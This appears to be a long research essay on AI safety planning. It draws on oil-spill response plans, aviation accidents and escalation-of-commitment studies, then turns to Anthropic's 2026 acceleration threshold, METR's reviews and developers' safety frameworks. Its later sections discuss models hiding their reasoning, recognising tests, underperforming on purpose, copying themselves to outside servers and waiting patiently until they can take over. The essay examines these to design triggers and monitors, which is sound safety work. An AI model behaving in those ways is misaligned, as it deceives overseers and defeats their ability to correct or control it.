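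Clarke criticises Alyeska's plan for having too little detail, even though the case seems like strong evidence against detail. About two thirds of the document was maps and equipment lists, and only two pages described the large spill. Those pages included no bad weather, missing equipment or disagreement about who was in charge. Clarke contrasts this with nuclear plant operators and airline pilots, who use simulators to practise responding to failures. If Alyeska had planned for a storm in the same detail, it might have discovered that it had no way to deal with a spill that size.

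In his later book *Mission Improbable*, Clarke calls such plans "fantasy documents". Organisations write them for disasters they can't control, such as a nuclear attack or a huge oil spill, and the plans reassure the public even though they have no chance of working. Guillén (2001) reviewed the book and called it balanced and well researched. Grist (2010) interviewed Clarke after BP's oil well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico. BP's response plan for the Gulf listed walruses among the animals to protect, although none live there, which suggests that someone copied the passage from an Arctic plan and nobody checked it.

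Showing that such plans cause overconfidence is harder. Tankers had carried oil from Alaska for 12 years without a catastrophe, and Clarke thinks this probably gave people a false sense of security. A Coast Guard vice-admiral who heard about the spill said, "That's impossible," because "we have the perfect system". He might have been just as confident without Alyeska's plan. Clarke also studied cases in which planning had little chance of success, so we can't tell from them how often detailed plans mislead people in general.

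The case is also a problem for critics who want developers to publish plans so that outsiders can check them. State regulators insisted that Alyeska plan for a large spill, over the company's strong objections, but then approved two pages on it that assumed good weather. Alyeska stated that assumption openly, so anyone could have asked what would happen in a storm. An AI developer could make the same mistake by describing how it would contain a misaligned AI when all its monitors work and every employee can be reached.

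### Ranges, assumptions and conditions

The economist Charles Manski has long criticised what he calls "incredible certitude", meaning exact policy predictions that rest on assumptions nobody has good reason to believe. In one of his examples, the Congressional Budget Office estimated in March 2010 that the health care bill then before Congress would reduce federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years. The office gave no range, although the result depended on how employers, insurers and patients would respond to a complicated new law.

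Manski recommends that analysts first report what they can conclude from the data with the weakest assumptions, which is usually a wide range. They can then add stronger assumptions one at a time and show how each narrows the range. Suppose a developer investigates 100 suspicious actions by its AI and finds that 10 were sabotage and 70 were harmless, but can't explain the other 20.

| Assumption about the 20 unexplained actions | Share of all 100 that were sabotage |
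|---|---|
| None | 10% to 30% |
| At least as likely to be sabotage as the explained ones | 12.5% to 30% |
| Exactly as likely to be sabotage as the explained ones | 12.5% |

The last figure depends on a doubtful assumption, since a scheming AI would try to make its sabotage hard to explain. A developer that published only that figure would be hiding the assumption. With the whole table, readers who reject the assumption can use one of the ranges instead.

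Officials don't always welcome ranges. Manski likes to repeat a story in which President Lyndon Johnson told an economist, "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number." But ordinary readers seem to cope with them. In 2020 Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues published five experiments with 5,780 people, including readers of the BBC News website. When the figures came with a statement of uncertainty, people noticed it and trusted the figures only a little less. Most of that drop came when the uncertainty was expressed in words instead of as a numerical range.

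Ranges don't help if the people giving them are overconfident, though. In one experiment, Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked Harvard business students for ranges so wide that the true answer should fall outside only 2% of the time, but it fell outside more than 40% of the time. A developer that gives a range of 1% to 3% for the risk of sabotage may therefore mislead readers as badly as one that gives 1.3%. The developer would be more believable if it also published how often its earlier ranges contained the right answer.

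The long series of steps is the feature of the developer's imaginary sentence with the strongest evidence against it, provided that the steps form a single story and readers use that story to judge how likely success is. Exact numbers do harm mainly when they are falsely precise, and replacing them with vague words often makes matters worse. A confident tone is harder to judge. In experiments where two people held different evidence and had to agree on an answer, the one with strong evidence usually sounded more confident and persuaded the other. Their confidence was a useful signal because it matched the evidence, which Alyeska's confidence did not.

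The researchers in these studies didn't test whether stating the conditions under which a plan would change protects readers from overconfidence, so the results don't count for or against doing so. There appears to be no published experiment on how people react to AI safety plans with different amounts of detail. The AI Futures Project could easily run one by showing some readers Plan A as it stands and others a version without the citizen's dividend, then asking both groups how likely the plan is to work.

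## Whether detailed plans trap the people who write them

Even people who judge a plan's chances correctly at the start may keep following it after it stops making sense. If detail makes this more likely, that is another reason not to write detailed plans for superintelligence. Psychologists have studied two ways this happens.

Plan continuation bias is the tendency to keep to a course of action after conditions have changed against it, usually because people miss the change or give it too little weight. Escalation of commitment is when people put more into a failing course because of what they have already put into it. A hiker who walks on because she hasn't noticed the clouds building shows plan continuation bias. If she sees them but walks on because she doesn't want to waste six hours of climbing, she is escalating her commitment. A better weather forecast would help her in the first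 case but probably not in the second.

### Pressing on to the runway

On March 5, 2000, air traffic controllers brought Southwest Airlines Flight 1455 towards Burbank, California, too high and too fast. The airline's rules required the plane to be at a steady speed and on the right path by 1,000 feet above the runway. At that height it was more than 50 knots too fast and descending at over three times the desired rate. The captain thought he could still land. The first officer saw that the plane was outside the limits but said nothing because the captain was already doing all he could to correct it. The plane ran off the end of the runway, went through a fence and crossed a street. Two passengers were seriously injured.

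In *The Limits of Expertise*, Dismukes, Berman and Loukopoulos (2006), working with NASA, reviewed this crash and the 18 other US airline accidents between 1991 and 2000 that investigators blamed mainly on the crew. They asked why any crew with only the information these pilots had might have made the same mistakes. In an article for the Flight Safety Foundation, Berman and Dismukes (2006) reported that plan continuation bias was apparent in at least nine of the 19 accidents. The researchers knew how each flight had ended and didn't compare these flights with ones that landed safely, so the figure doesn't show how much the bias raises the risk of an accident.

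Berman and Dismukes think the bias has several causes that reinforce one another. Airlines want flights to be punctual and cheap as well as safe, and if safety rules read like suggestions, pilots may give the schedule more weight than they realise. People will often accept a tiny chance of disaster to avoid a certain inconvenience, such as a go-around, in which the crew breaks off the landing and climbs away. People are also slow to notice evidence that contradicts what they expect, and pilots get that evidence in fragments, which they have to piece together while flying. As the approach gets harder, they have less attention left to judge whether it will work.

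In June 1999 the crew of American Airlines Flight 1420 kept changing their plan as a thunderstorm reached Little Rock, Arkansas. They accepted a different runway, tried a visual approach and then switched to an instrument approach. But they never gave up on landing, and the plane crashed, killing 11 people, including the captain. A plan with many branches can fail in the same way if every branch pursues the same goal.

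Most landings of this kind end well, so pilots learn from experience to take more risks. If one in 10,000 ended in a crash, a pilot who had made 100 of them would have a 99% chance of never having crashed.

Rhoda and Pawlak (1999), in *An Assessment of Thunderstorm Penetrations and Deviations by Commercial Aircraft*, studied a much larger number of ordinary flights. They compared weather records with the paths of planes arriving in Dallas and Fort Worth on nine stormy days in 1997 and counted how often pilots flew into heavy storms instead of around them.

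| Encounters with heavy storms | Flew into the storm |
|---|---|
| Within 25 km of the airport | 266 of 297 (90%) |
| Farther than 25 km | 157 of 611 (26%) |
| Another plane had used the route in the past 10 minutes | 344 of 610 (56%) |
| No plane had used it in the past 10 minutes | 79 of 298 (27%) |
| Farther than 25 km, over 15 minutes late | 14 of 36 (39%) |
| Farther than 25 km, not late | 31 of 175 (18%) |

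Pilots seem to have become much less willing to turn aside as they neared their destination, but bias isn't the only possible reason. Rhoda and Pawlak point out that planes near an airport have less room to turn, their radar picks up more clutter from the ground, and their crews are busier. Controllers also pass on wind warnings there, so a pilot who hears none may reasonably feel safer. Following a plane that has just got through can be sensible, although dangerous winds can build up in the few minutes between two planes. The difference between late and punctual planes is harder to explain without pressure to keep to the schedule, but only 36 of the encounters involved late planes.

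### A written exit that pilots rarely take

Airlines require crews to abandon the landing and go around if a plane isn't stable by a set height on approach. Blajev and Curtis (2017) report in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* that 3.5% to 4% of approaches are unstable and that crews go around in only about 3% of those cases. At the higher rate, crews would land from about 388 of the 400 unstable approaches in every 10,000.

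The rule states both the trigger and the response, yet crews ignored it, which is evidence against the view that a written trigger is enough. Blajev and Curtis drew on surveys of 2,340 pilots and 128 airline managers to find out why. Pilots thought the criteria were unrealistic, and managers generally paid little attention to whether crews followed the rule. According to FlightGlobal, crews that continued an unstable approach had also discussed possible threats much less than crews that went around. But the pilots were recalling decisions they had already made, which may have biased their memories.

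Some of the pilots' doubts were reasonable. The criteria can require a go-around when the risk of landing is very low, and crews reported that about one go-around in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome. However, a Flight Safety Foundation study of 16 years of runway excursions, in which a plane leaves the runway, found that a go-around could have prevented 83% of them. Just over half of the excursions during landing had followed a fully stable approach, so going around after every unstable approach would not have prevented those.

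Blajev and Curtis recommend that airlines set criteria pilots can take seriously, and that managers set targets for compliance and follow up every unstable landing without punishing the crew. They think automatic alerts could be the most effective single measure. Berman and Dismukes want airlines to treat the criteria as firm rules rather than guidelines. An airline can follow both sets of recommendations by first removing the criteria its pilots have good reason to ignore and then enforcing the rest.

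### Putting more into a failing course

In 1976 the psychologist Barry Staw asked business students to play an executive at a struggling company. Some chose which of two divisions would receive $10 million for research, while others learned that another executive had already made the choice. All the students then saw how the divisions had performed over the next five years and split another $20 million between the two.

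According to *Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993), students who had chosen the division themselves gave it 64.8% of the new money (about $13 million) if it had done badly, but only 46.0% ($9.2 million) if it had done well. Students who hadn't made the first choice showed less of this pattern. Staw concluded that people put more money into a failing choice partly to justify having made it.

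Later researchers have had trouble repeating the result. Armstrong and colleagues changed the decision to one about advertising or product design and made seven comparisons using 365 students. On average, the students reinvested 54.1% after bad results and 55.2% after good ones. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Economics and Business Review*, used Staw's original scenario with a different group of 365 people. Their participants gave more money to successful projects, and it made no difference who had chosen the project first. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reported partial support for Staw.

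Staw asked the students who made the first choice to explain it briefly in writing, but Białek and colleagues left this step out. If writing a justification commits people to a choice, the omission could explain why Białek and colleagues found no escalation. But Armstrong and colleagues kept the written explanation and also found little escalation. Writing a few lines to a researcher therefore doesn't seem to be enough to trap people, though publishing a hundred-page plan under a company's name might be.

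Armstrong and colleagues also point out that Staw's students didn't have enough information to tell which division was the better investment, so those who put more into a failing one weren't necessarily wrong. Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020) avoided this problem in *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*. Their participants worked to earn a lottery and could then swap it for a plainly better one, but 23% kept the worse lottery. Only about a third of this effect came from people's general tendency to overvalue what they own.

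The causes of escalation may be stronger outside the laboratory, where a failed project can damage a career. In 2012 Dustin Sleesman and colleagues combined the results of many studies and found that a threat to the decision-maker's ego was one of the strongest causes. A manager may also gain from continuing a bad project until it succeeds or someone else takes it over. Other people can add to the pressure because they tend to trust someone who sticks to a plan more than someone who abandons it.

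### The Shoreham nuclear plant

Jerry Ross and Staw found a much larger example on Long Island, New York. In the 1960s the local electricity company announced that it would build a nuclear plant at Shoreham for about $75 million. By the time the company agreed to abandon the finished plant in 1989, it had spent more than $5 billion and had never sold the plant's power commercially.

The causes changed as the project went on. At first, the plant looked like a good investment because demand for electricity was growing and nuclear power was expected to be cheap. The company's leaders then spent years publicly defending it. By the 1980s, the company had spent so much on the plant that abandoning it could have led to bankruptcy. Meanwhile, local officials had concluded that they couldn't safely evacuate the area in an accident, and they refused to take part in an emergency plan.

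A company can be right to finish a project that has already cost too much. Suppose a half-built plant will be worth $1 billion when finished and needs another $500 million. The company should finish it, whether it has already spent $100 million or $3 billion. But if engineers give the same $500 million estimate five times in a row and only the fifth is right, the company will spend $2.5 billion on a plant worth $1 billion, although every decision looked profitable when it was made.

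A spending limit of $1 billion, set at the start, would have stopped the work after two rounds. Such a limit is crude, because it can stop a project that is nearly finished. But it doesn't depend on the next estimate being right, so it is useful when people's estimates of the remaining work are too hopeful, as Buehler and colleagues found with their students' deadlines.

The company finally abandoned the Shoreham plant when New York State agreed to a settlement that let the company recover much of the cost from its customers. Better information about the plant would not have been enough to make the company abandon it, because the company also needed a way to survive without it.

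### Deciding beforehand when to leave

In 1992 Itamar Simonson and Staw tested several ways of reducing escalation. People put less money into a failing product if they had set minimum targets in advance and understood that they would change course if the product fell short. Making failure less threatening also helped, as did telling people they would be judged on how they made the decision instead of how it turned out. Encouraging them to think more carefully about the alternatives made little difference.

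These results need more testing. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists one later replication attempt. In 2021, Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues followed the original procedure as closely as possible but couldn't repeat the finding about how people expected to be judged. The entry lists no replication of the finding about minimum targets.

An if-then intention goes further than a target by linking a situation to a response. In experiments published in 2007, Marlone Henderson, Peter Gollwitzer and Gabriele Oettingen had some people resolve to switch strategy if they got disappointing feedback. These people were more likely to leave a failing strategy than people who had only the general goal of using the best one. Others resolved to think about how things were going if the feedback was disappointing. They took more account of recent signs of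 improvement, while those who had resolved to switch tended to switch despite such signs.

An AI developer could use both case-by-case review and automatic responses. If a monitor missed a few planted attacks in an internal trial, the developer could review the evidence before deciding what to do. But if its most capable model had copied itself to an outside server, the developer would do better to shut the model down first and review the evidence afterwards. Automatic responses make most sense when stopping by mistake would do much less harm than continuing by mistake.

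Companies can also have someone who didn't start a project decide whether to continue it. Staw, Sigal Barsade and Kenneth Koput studied 132 California banks over nine years and found that those with more turnover among senior managers more readily recognised and wrote off bad loans. This suggests that people find it easier to admit a failure that isn't theirs, although new managers also have a selfish reason to write off bad loans, because they can blame the losses on their predecessors.

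Changing the decision-maker doesn't always work. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy* records mixed results from a 2022 study that tested this. Białek and colleagues cite research showing that people can also feel bound by what others have invested. For example, people were more willing to go on eating a bland cake if someone else had put time, effort and money into baking it. A reviewer who admires the team may likewise feel bound by what it has invested in its safety method.

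### How an AI developer could get trapped

Suppose a company relies on reading its models' written reasoning to catch sabotage. It has spent two years on the method, and its head of safety has said publicly that it works. A test then shows that the newest model sometimes leaves its real reasons out of that reasoning. The team asks for another six months to make the reasoning more reliable.

This could be escalation, but it could also be the right decision. Hobbhahn thought it was worth giving up a lot to keep models' reasoning readable, and starting again with another method might take two years. To tell the difference, the company should leave the past two years out of the comparison. If the team thinks the present method has a 20% chance of working after six more months, and another method that is ready now has a 60% chance, the work already done is no reason to keep relying on the present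 one. The company could avoid much of the argument by deciding beforehand that if the method still misses more than a set share of planted sabotage by a certain date, another team will review it and the company will use the backup in the meantime.

A timetable creates a different danger, which is that staff may fix problems one by one without considering whether together they justify a delay. Suppose the company plans to launch a model on June 1. In April a test gives an odd result, in early May an outside tester reports a problem, and in late May an engineer finds a gap in the monitoring. Each finding seems small enough to fix before the launch, and the staff who should be considering them together are busy fixing them. The company needs someone who isn't working on the launch to review all the findings and ask whether it would have chosen this date if it had known about them in March.

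Developers usually have more time than pilots do, and can call a meeting or spend a week on a puzzling result. They will lose some of this advantage if AI speeds up their research, and Greenblatt and Larsen already expect real companies to drift past the point where they should pause.

A run of safe launches can mislead a developer much as it misleads pilots. If each launch carried an independent 2% chance of disaster, a company would still have an 82% chance of completing ten launches without a disaster. Its staff might then conclude that their limits were too strict. But ten safe launches would be only very weak evidence against a 2% risk per launch, though fair evidence against a 30% risk.

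### A company without a plan is on a course too

Critics of the developers can reply that refusing to write a plan doesn't avoid these traps. A developer that trains a larger model each year is already following a course, and it has hired staff, leased data centres and made promises to investors on the assumption that it will continue. Without a written plan, it also has no stated point at which to stop.

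The evidence mostly supports this reply. The pilots at Burbank didn't need a detailed document to become attached to landing there, and Staw's students wrote at most a few lines. A company can become financially dependent on training larger models whether or not it has written a safety plan. It can also follow each new model's test results closely, as Shah recommends, without ever asking whether it should be on this course. Shah's willingness to stop scaling is a partial safeguard against this.

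However, the reply doesn't show that writing a plan makes people more likely to leave a bad course. Pilots break their written rule in about 97% of the cases it covers. A public plan could also trap a leader by tying their reputation to one method. That isn't inevitable. Anthropic has retired a published alignment goal, and companies have sometimes abandoned written pledges that they should probably have kept.

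None of these studies compared people who had detailed plans with people who had sketchy ones, so they don't show that detail in itself traps anyone. They give more reason to worry about particular kinds of detail. A developer is more likely to be trapped by its plan if it commits to a single method, treats a launch date as the goal, or counts completed steps as success even when they aren't making its AI safer. The risk also grows if it lets its backup plan go out of date, as the German general staff had done by 1914.

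Other details should make a plan easier to abandon. The developer can state the minimum result it needs from a method, when it will check, and what it will do if the method falls short. Its staff should help set these limits, because they are more likely to follow a limit they think marks a real danger. Someone who didn't choose the method should review it, and should be able to recommend stopping without anyone having to admit a mistake. At least one branch of the plan has to be not building the next model. Otherwise the company could keep changing its methods, as the crew at Little Rock kept changing their approach, without ever considering whether to turn back.

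The developer also has to be able to afford that branch. If a six-month pause would bankrupt it, its leaders will have a strong motive to explain away any result that would require one. It could keep enough cash for six months without a new model, negotiate data-centre leases that let it delay, and tell investors before they buy shares that it might have to use both.

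## Whether warning signs can be read in time to act

A developer that is able to stop still has to learn in time that it should. Shah's short planning horizon and the triggers in an adaptive plan both depend on this. They fail if a danger becomes visible too late to respond to, or never becomes visible.

### Triggers for something that keeps doubling

Planners set a trigger below the limit by as much as conditions will change during the lead time. If something grows by doubling, they have to divide instead of subtract:

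*trigger = limit ÷ 2^(lead time ÷ doubling time)*

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a developer needs 12 months to make its security much stronger, and wants to finish before its models can complete tasks that would take a skilled person 100 hours. If task length doubles every 4 months, it will double three times in that period, so the developer has to start when its models can handle 12.5-hour tasks. If task length doubles every 2 months, it will double six times, and the developer has to start at about 1.6 hours, when the 100-hour mark still looks far away.

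| Doubling time | Highest safe trigger for a 12-month response |
|---|---|
| 7 months | 30 hours |
| 4 months | 12.5 hours |
| 3.5 months | 9.3 hours |
| 2 months | 1.6 hours |

Suppose the developer starts work on the security when its models can handle 12.5-hour tasks, and the doubling time then falls to 2 months. The models will reach the limit halfway through the work, and by the time the security is ready they will be handling 800-hour tasks. If the developer could finish in 4 months instead of 12, it could wait to start until its models handled 25-hour tasks, even with the shorter doubling time.

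The rows for 7 and 3.5 months use real estimates. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete about half the time, in hours of human work. It first estimated that this length doubled every 7 months. The post *METR Time Horizons* gives about 3.5 months for models released in 2024 and 2025, or roughly tenfold growth in a year. A developer that had set its trigger by the older figure would have had six months to do a year's work. METR's tasks cover only coding, which developers concentrate on, so other abilities may be growing more slowly.

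### How Anthropic judged its own acceleration

In 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether it had reached a threshold for the speed of progress. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, the company's policy sets two conditions for the threshold. One year must bring as much progress as two years would have at the earlier pace, and automated research must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase.

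Anthropic had trouble telling how close it was to automating research. Its February risk report argued, based partly on a staff survey, that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and agreed with the conclusion, but found the evidence inadequate. The survey was too small, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. It had also overlooked that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating all of it. METR suggested looking for evidence that would change earlier.

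By August, partial automation had become the main issue. In its public risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less sure in the private version, which METR was allowed to read. Its central estimate there was just under 2. It thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one set of the private figures and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration.

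In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold by then. Most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not.

The nonprofit METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5, the same day as that review. Its staff had spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

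Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmarks had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

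METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR's evaluators were confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. But much of their evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so the finding may not carry over to messier work. The public also can't check the strongest evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

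So even evaluators with unusual access couldn't reliably tell a speed-up of 1.5 from one of 2.8, and Anthropic's threshold was exactly 2. Arguing over whether the figure was 1.97 or 2 is therefore close to meaningless, and a developer needs a rule for when it can't tell whether it has crossed the threshold. If acting too late would be ten times as bad as acting unnecessarily, it should act once the chance that it has crossed is above one in eleven, or about 9%. By that rule, a developer that considered a crossing "plausible" would probably have to act.

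### Acting on a forecast

On November 10, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. Expectations were enough because the company's policy applies if it will "observe or expect" the doubling. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. The statements are compatible because the earlier one was only about that model, while the filing was about where the company's research is heading.

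A good reason to use forecasts here is that much of Anthropic's evidence, as the company acknowledged in the filing, came from "lagging indicators". Zinner points out that by the time benchmark scores show that progress has sped up, the research behind them is already finished. Anthropic also admitted that it had previously recognized a significant acceleration only after it had happened. If the company had crossed the threshold by July 15, it took almost four months to say so. At the 3.5-month doubling rate, task length would have more than doubled in that time.

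Calendar delays may also allow more research than they used to. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, tries to work out how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, and from reading it she thinks the company has already crossed the threshold. Her estimate has three steps:

1. Models improve through more computing power and better algorithms. If computing power grows at its old rate, algorithms must improve roughly 2 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double.
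2. Researchers need computing power for experiments as well as their own labour. In a simple model where these matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or about 4 to 9 times.
3. Researchers use up the easier ideas sooner, so keeping up the faster pace takes still more labour, perhaps 10 times as much as without AI.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is consistent with Cotra's figure, although people can misjudge their own productivity. If Cotra's figure is right, the company's researchers would do the equivalent of 20 weeks of their own work during a two-week review of a worrying test result. Their experiments would still have to wait for computing power, so the models would improve in those two weeks by about as much as they used to in four.

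Cotra adds that if the acceleration feeds on itself, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A 12-month response would then have to start immediately. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge how thorough it was.

A forecast can set off a trigger earlier than an observation, but it can also be wrong. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's own team hadn't expected substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, co-author of the AI Futures Project's roadmap for developers, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. If Anthropic's trigger had depended only on forecasts like these, it would not have gone off. Anthropic's "observe or expect" rule is better because either an observation or a forecast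 can set off the trigger.

Forecasts are also harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic hasn't said which future models it has in mind, or how much acceleration it expects from them and when, and it redacted its forecasts for future models. It did announce that it had met the threshold, which a company trying to avoid scrutiny would be unlikely to do. But a less willing company could delay the same announcement for months by forecasting slightly slower progress, and no outsider could show that the forecast was wrong.

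Developers could make this harder by giving each forecast to an outside evaluator before training starts, sealed if it contains secrets. The evaluator could later publish how far off the forecast was. If a developer's forecasts kept turning out too low, the evaluator could require a lower trigger.

### Room for error

Shah would allow for uncertain measurements by setting a test's alarm level below the level a developer considers dangerous. He told 80,000 Hours that if a model tested a month ago was under the alarm level, today's model shouldn't be dangerous, because capabilities don't suddenly jump as inputs grow. The company doesn't have to repeat every test before every launch. Shah thinks this leads to better testing, because a company in a hurry to launch will want any test it must run first to be as quick as possible. Google DeepMind has taken this approach since it first published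 its frontier safety framework.

Suppose danger begins at 100 hours and the alarm is set at 50. With a doubling time of 4 months, a model just below the alarm would be followed a month later by one at about 59 hours, still well below 100. With a doubling time of 1 month, the next model would be at about 100. The developer therefore has to widen the margin or test more often as progress speeds up.

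The right margin also depends on the planned response. In the slower case, the alarm gives four months' notice, which is plenty of time to cancel a launch but not enough for a year of security work. A developer may therefore need two triggers for the same danger, a low one for starting the slow work and a higher one for stopping.

Shah doesn't rely on margins when a company's case for safety depends on a model's good behaviour. Because behaviour can change more abruptly than capabilities, he thinks the company then has to test each new version before releasing it. Even that may be too late, he points out, because staff often use a model internally before the public can, and a misaligned model could more easily cause trouble inside the company, where it has more permissions.

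### When the tests stop working

A margin is useful only if the tests measure roughly what they are supposed to. The *International AI Safety Report* warns that pre-release tests don't reliably predict how a model will behave in use, and that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. A model can look safer than it is by behaving better during tests, or less capable than it is by deliberately doing worse. Testing more often won't help much in either case.

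Anthropic accepts that this could affect its conclusions. The limitations listed in its *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, include that models might have "stronger covert capabilities than we believe", that they may recognise tests more often than the company thinks, and that their capabilities and tendencies could change suddenly as they grow.

A test can also fail simply because a model gets nearly everything right, so the test can't measure how much better the next model is. According to a blog commentary on the August report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), this had happened to the company's best task-based tests of automated research. Anthropic still rated the risk as low, but with less confidence. A developer can avoid this by preparing harder tests well before it needs them, although a realistic 1,000-hour task is expensive to build and slow to run.

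Sometimes people don't notice that a safeguard is faulty, even when no model has deceived them. The same commentary mentions a gap in Anthropic's classifiers, the automated filters that look for dangerous requests. The gap concerned known chemical and biological weapons, and the company took eleven months to notice it. A plan should therefore include regular checks on the monitors themselves, such as sending them fake dangerous requests every week.

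### From AI that can't take over to AI that can

The hardest case for Shah is an AI that behaves well only because it isn't yet powerful enough to succeed if it behaved badly. He grants that safety methods have to keep working once AI is able to take over, and that an AI might know roughly when it reaches that point and do nothing suspicious until then.

Shah has several reasons for thinking people can manage this. Developers train models on tasks that last days or weeks, perhaps a month at most, so a model that learns to cheat will probably learn to chase a high score over that period. Taking over the world would make sense only for a model with much longer-term goals. A model might acquire such goals anyway, but Shah doesn't expect this by default. He also expects early research on the underlying problems to help. In an online discussion, he added that the step from AI that can't take over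 to AI that can is much smaller than the step from today's models to superintelligence.

Critics reply that no signpost covers this step. An aligned model and a patient misaligned one would both behave well until the misaligned one could win, so people couldn't tell from good behaviour which one they had. Suppose people think there is a 20% chance that a model is secretly waiting. If a waiting model would pass every test, just as an aligned one would, the chance is still 20% after a thousand passed tests. But if a waiting model would fail one test in a hundred, independently each time, 300 passed tests in a row bring the chance down to about 1%.

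Much of the disagreement therefore depends on the order in which abilities develop. If models start scheming while they are still bad at hiding it, developers will catch some of them and can study what went wrong. If models learn to hide their intentions first, a clean record is very weak evidence that they aren't scheming. Shah concedes that good behaviour from present models doesn't settle which comes first.

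In its August report, Anthropic considers it very unlikely that its models have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has found. But if they do, it thinks its safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Its case therefore relies heavily on the models not having such misalignment.

### Planning for a danger that gives no warning

Triggers suit dangers that grow gradually and that people can measure. Good examples are the length of task a model can complete and how much it can help someone make a weapon, as long as the model isn't hiding what it can do. The speed of AI research is harder to measure, but outside evaluators with good access could at least narrow the range of estimates. Triggers don't suit a model that hides its intentions or a secret breakthrough.

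A plan can still deal with a hidden danger by basing precautions on a model's capabilities rather than its apparent intentions. A developer could start treating its models as untrusted once they are capable enough to sabotage its research, even if every test of their intentions has gone well. Because a model might underperform on capability tests on purpose, the developer should start earlier than it would if it took the scores at face value.

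An organization can also measure how well its staff find hidden problems. One team trains a model with a secret fault, and another team that doesn't know what the fault is tries to find it. A team that misses 26% of such faults would still find all ten in a ten-model test about 5% of the time, so a perfect score on ten models is encouraging but far from conclusive. Planted faults may also be easier to find than ones that arise on their own.

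Before taking a step that nobody could undo, such as giving AI control over the training of its successors, the developer should have good evidence that the step is safe. Ordinary triggers let the developer continue unless it sees something bad, but a patient misaligned AI would try to avoid showing any warning signs. The evidence might come from methods for examining a model's internal workings, if researchers can show that these methods reliably expose planted faults. If nobody can produce good enough evidence, the developer has to keep waiting, even if everything seems to be going smoothly.

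## What developers' published documents specify

A developer preparing for a danger that may give no warning has to decide early what evidence it needs and who can make it wait. Critics are partly right that the developers' published documents lack such conditions. The companies specify a good deal about weapons and cyberattacks, much less about AI that escapes their control, and very little about superintelligence.

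### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

The most thorough outside assessment is *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which applies 65 weighted criteria to the frameworks that twelve companies published after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. The criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, cover how a company identifies, measures and responds to risks, and who is responsible for them.

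The scores, published that December, ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%, so even the best practice fell well short on many criteria. Nearly all the companies failed to state in numbers how much risk they would accept, name a capability at which they would pause development, or search systematically for unknown risks.

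Shah's side could fairly dispute the first criterion, since a numerical limit on risk has little use if nobody can estimate the risk. The other two are harder to dismiss, because a company can organise a search for unknown risks without knowing what it will find, and it can name a capability it isn't ready for without predicting when that capability will arrive.

The scores are out of date for at least two companies. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and has revised it four times since. In May, OpenAI added a framework for meeting new laws, and in November it described the safeguards it uses during training.

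### Anthropic and OpenAI against the six parts

The table applies the six-part standard for adaptive plans to Anthropic's policy and roadmap, and to OpenAI's frameworks and November account. "Full" means the company has put that part in writing, whether or not the company would follow it under pressure.

| Part | Anthropic, misuse | Anthropic, loss of control | OpenAI, misuse | OpenAI, loss of control |
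|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated assumptions | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Signposts | Full | Partial | Full | Partial |
| Thresholds | Full | Partial | Full | Partial |
| Prepared actions | Full for known weapons, partial for new ones | Partial, mainly monitoring and reporting | Full | Partial, mainly stopping after a breach |
| Named decider | Full | Full | Partial | Partial |
| Review date | Full | Full | Full | Full |

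Both companies set specific review schedules. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to publishing a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to considering an update to the safety report on its most capable models every six months and to reassessing the whole framework every twelve.

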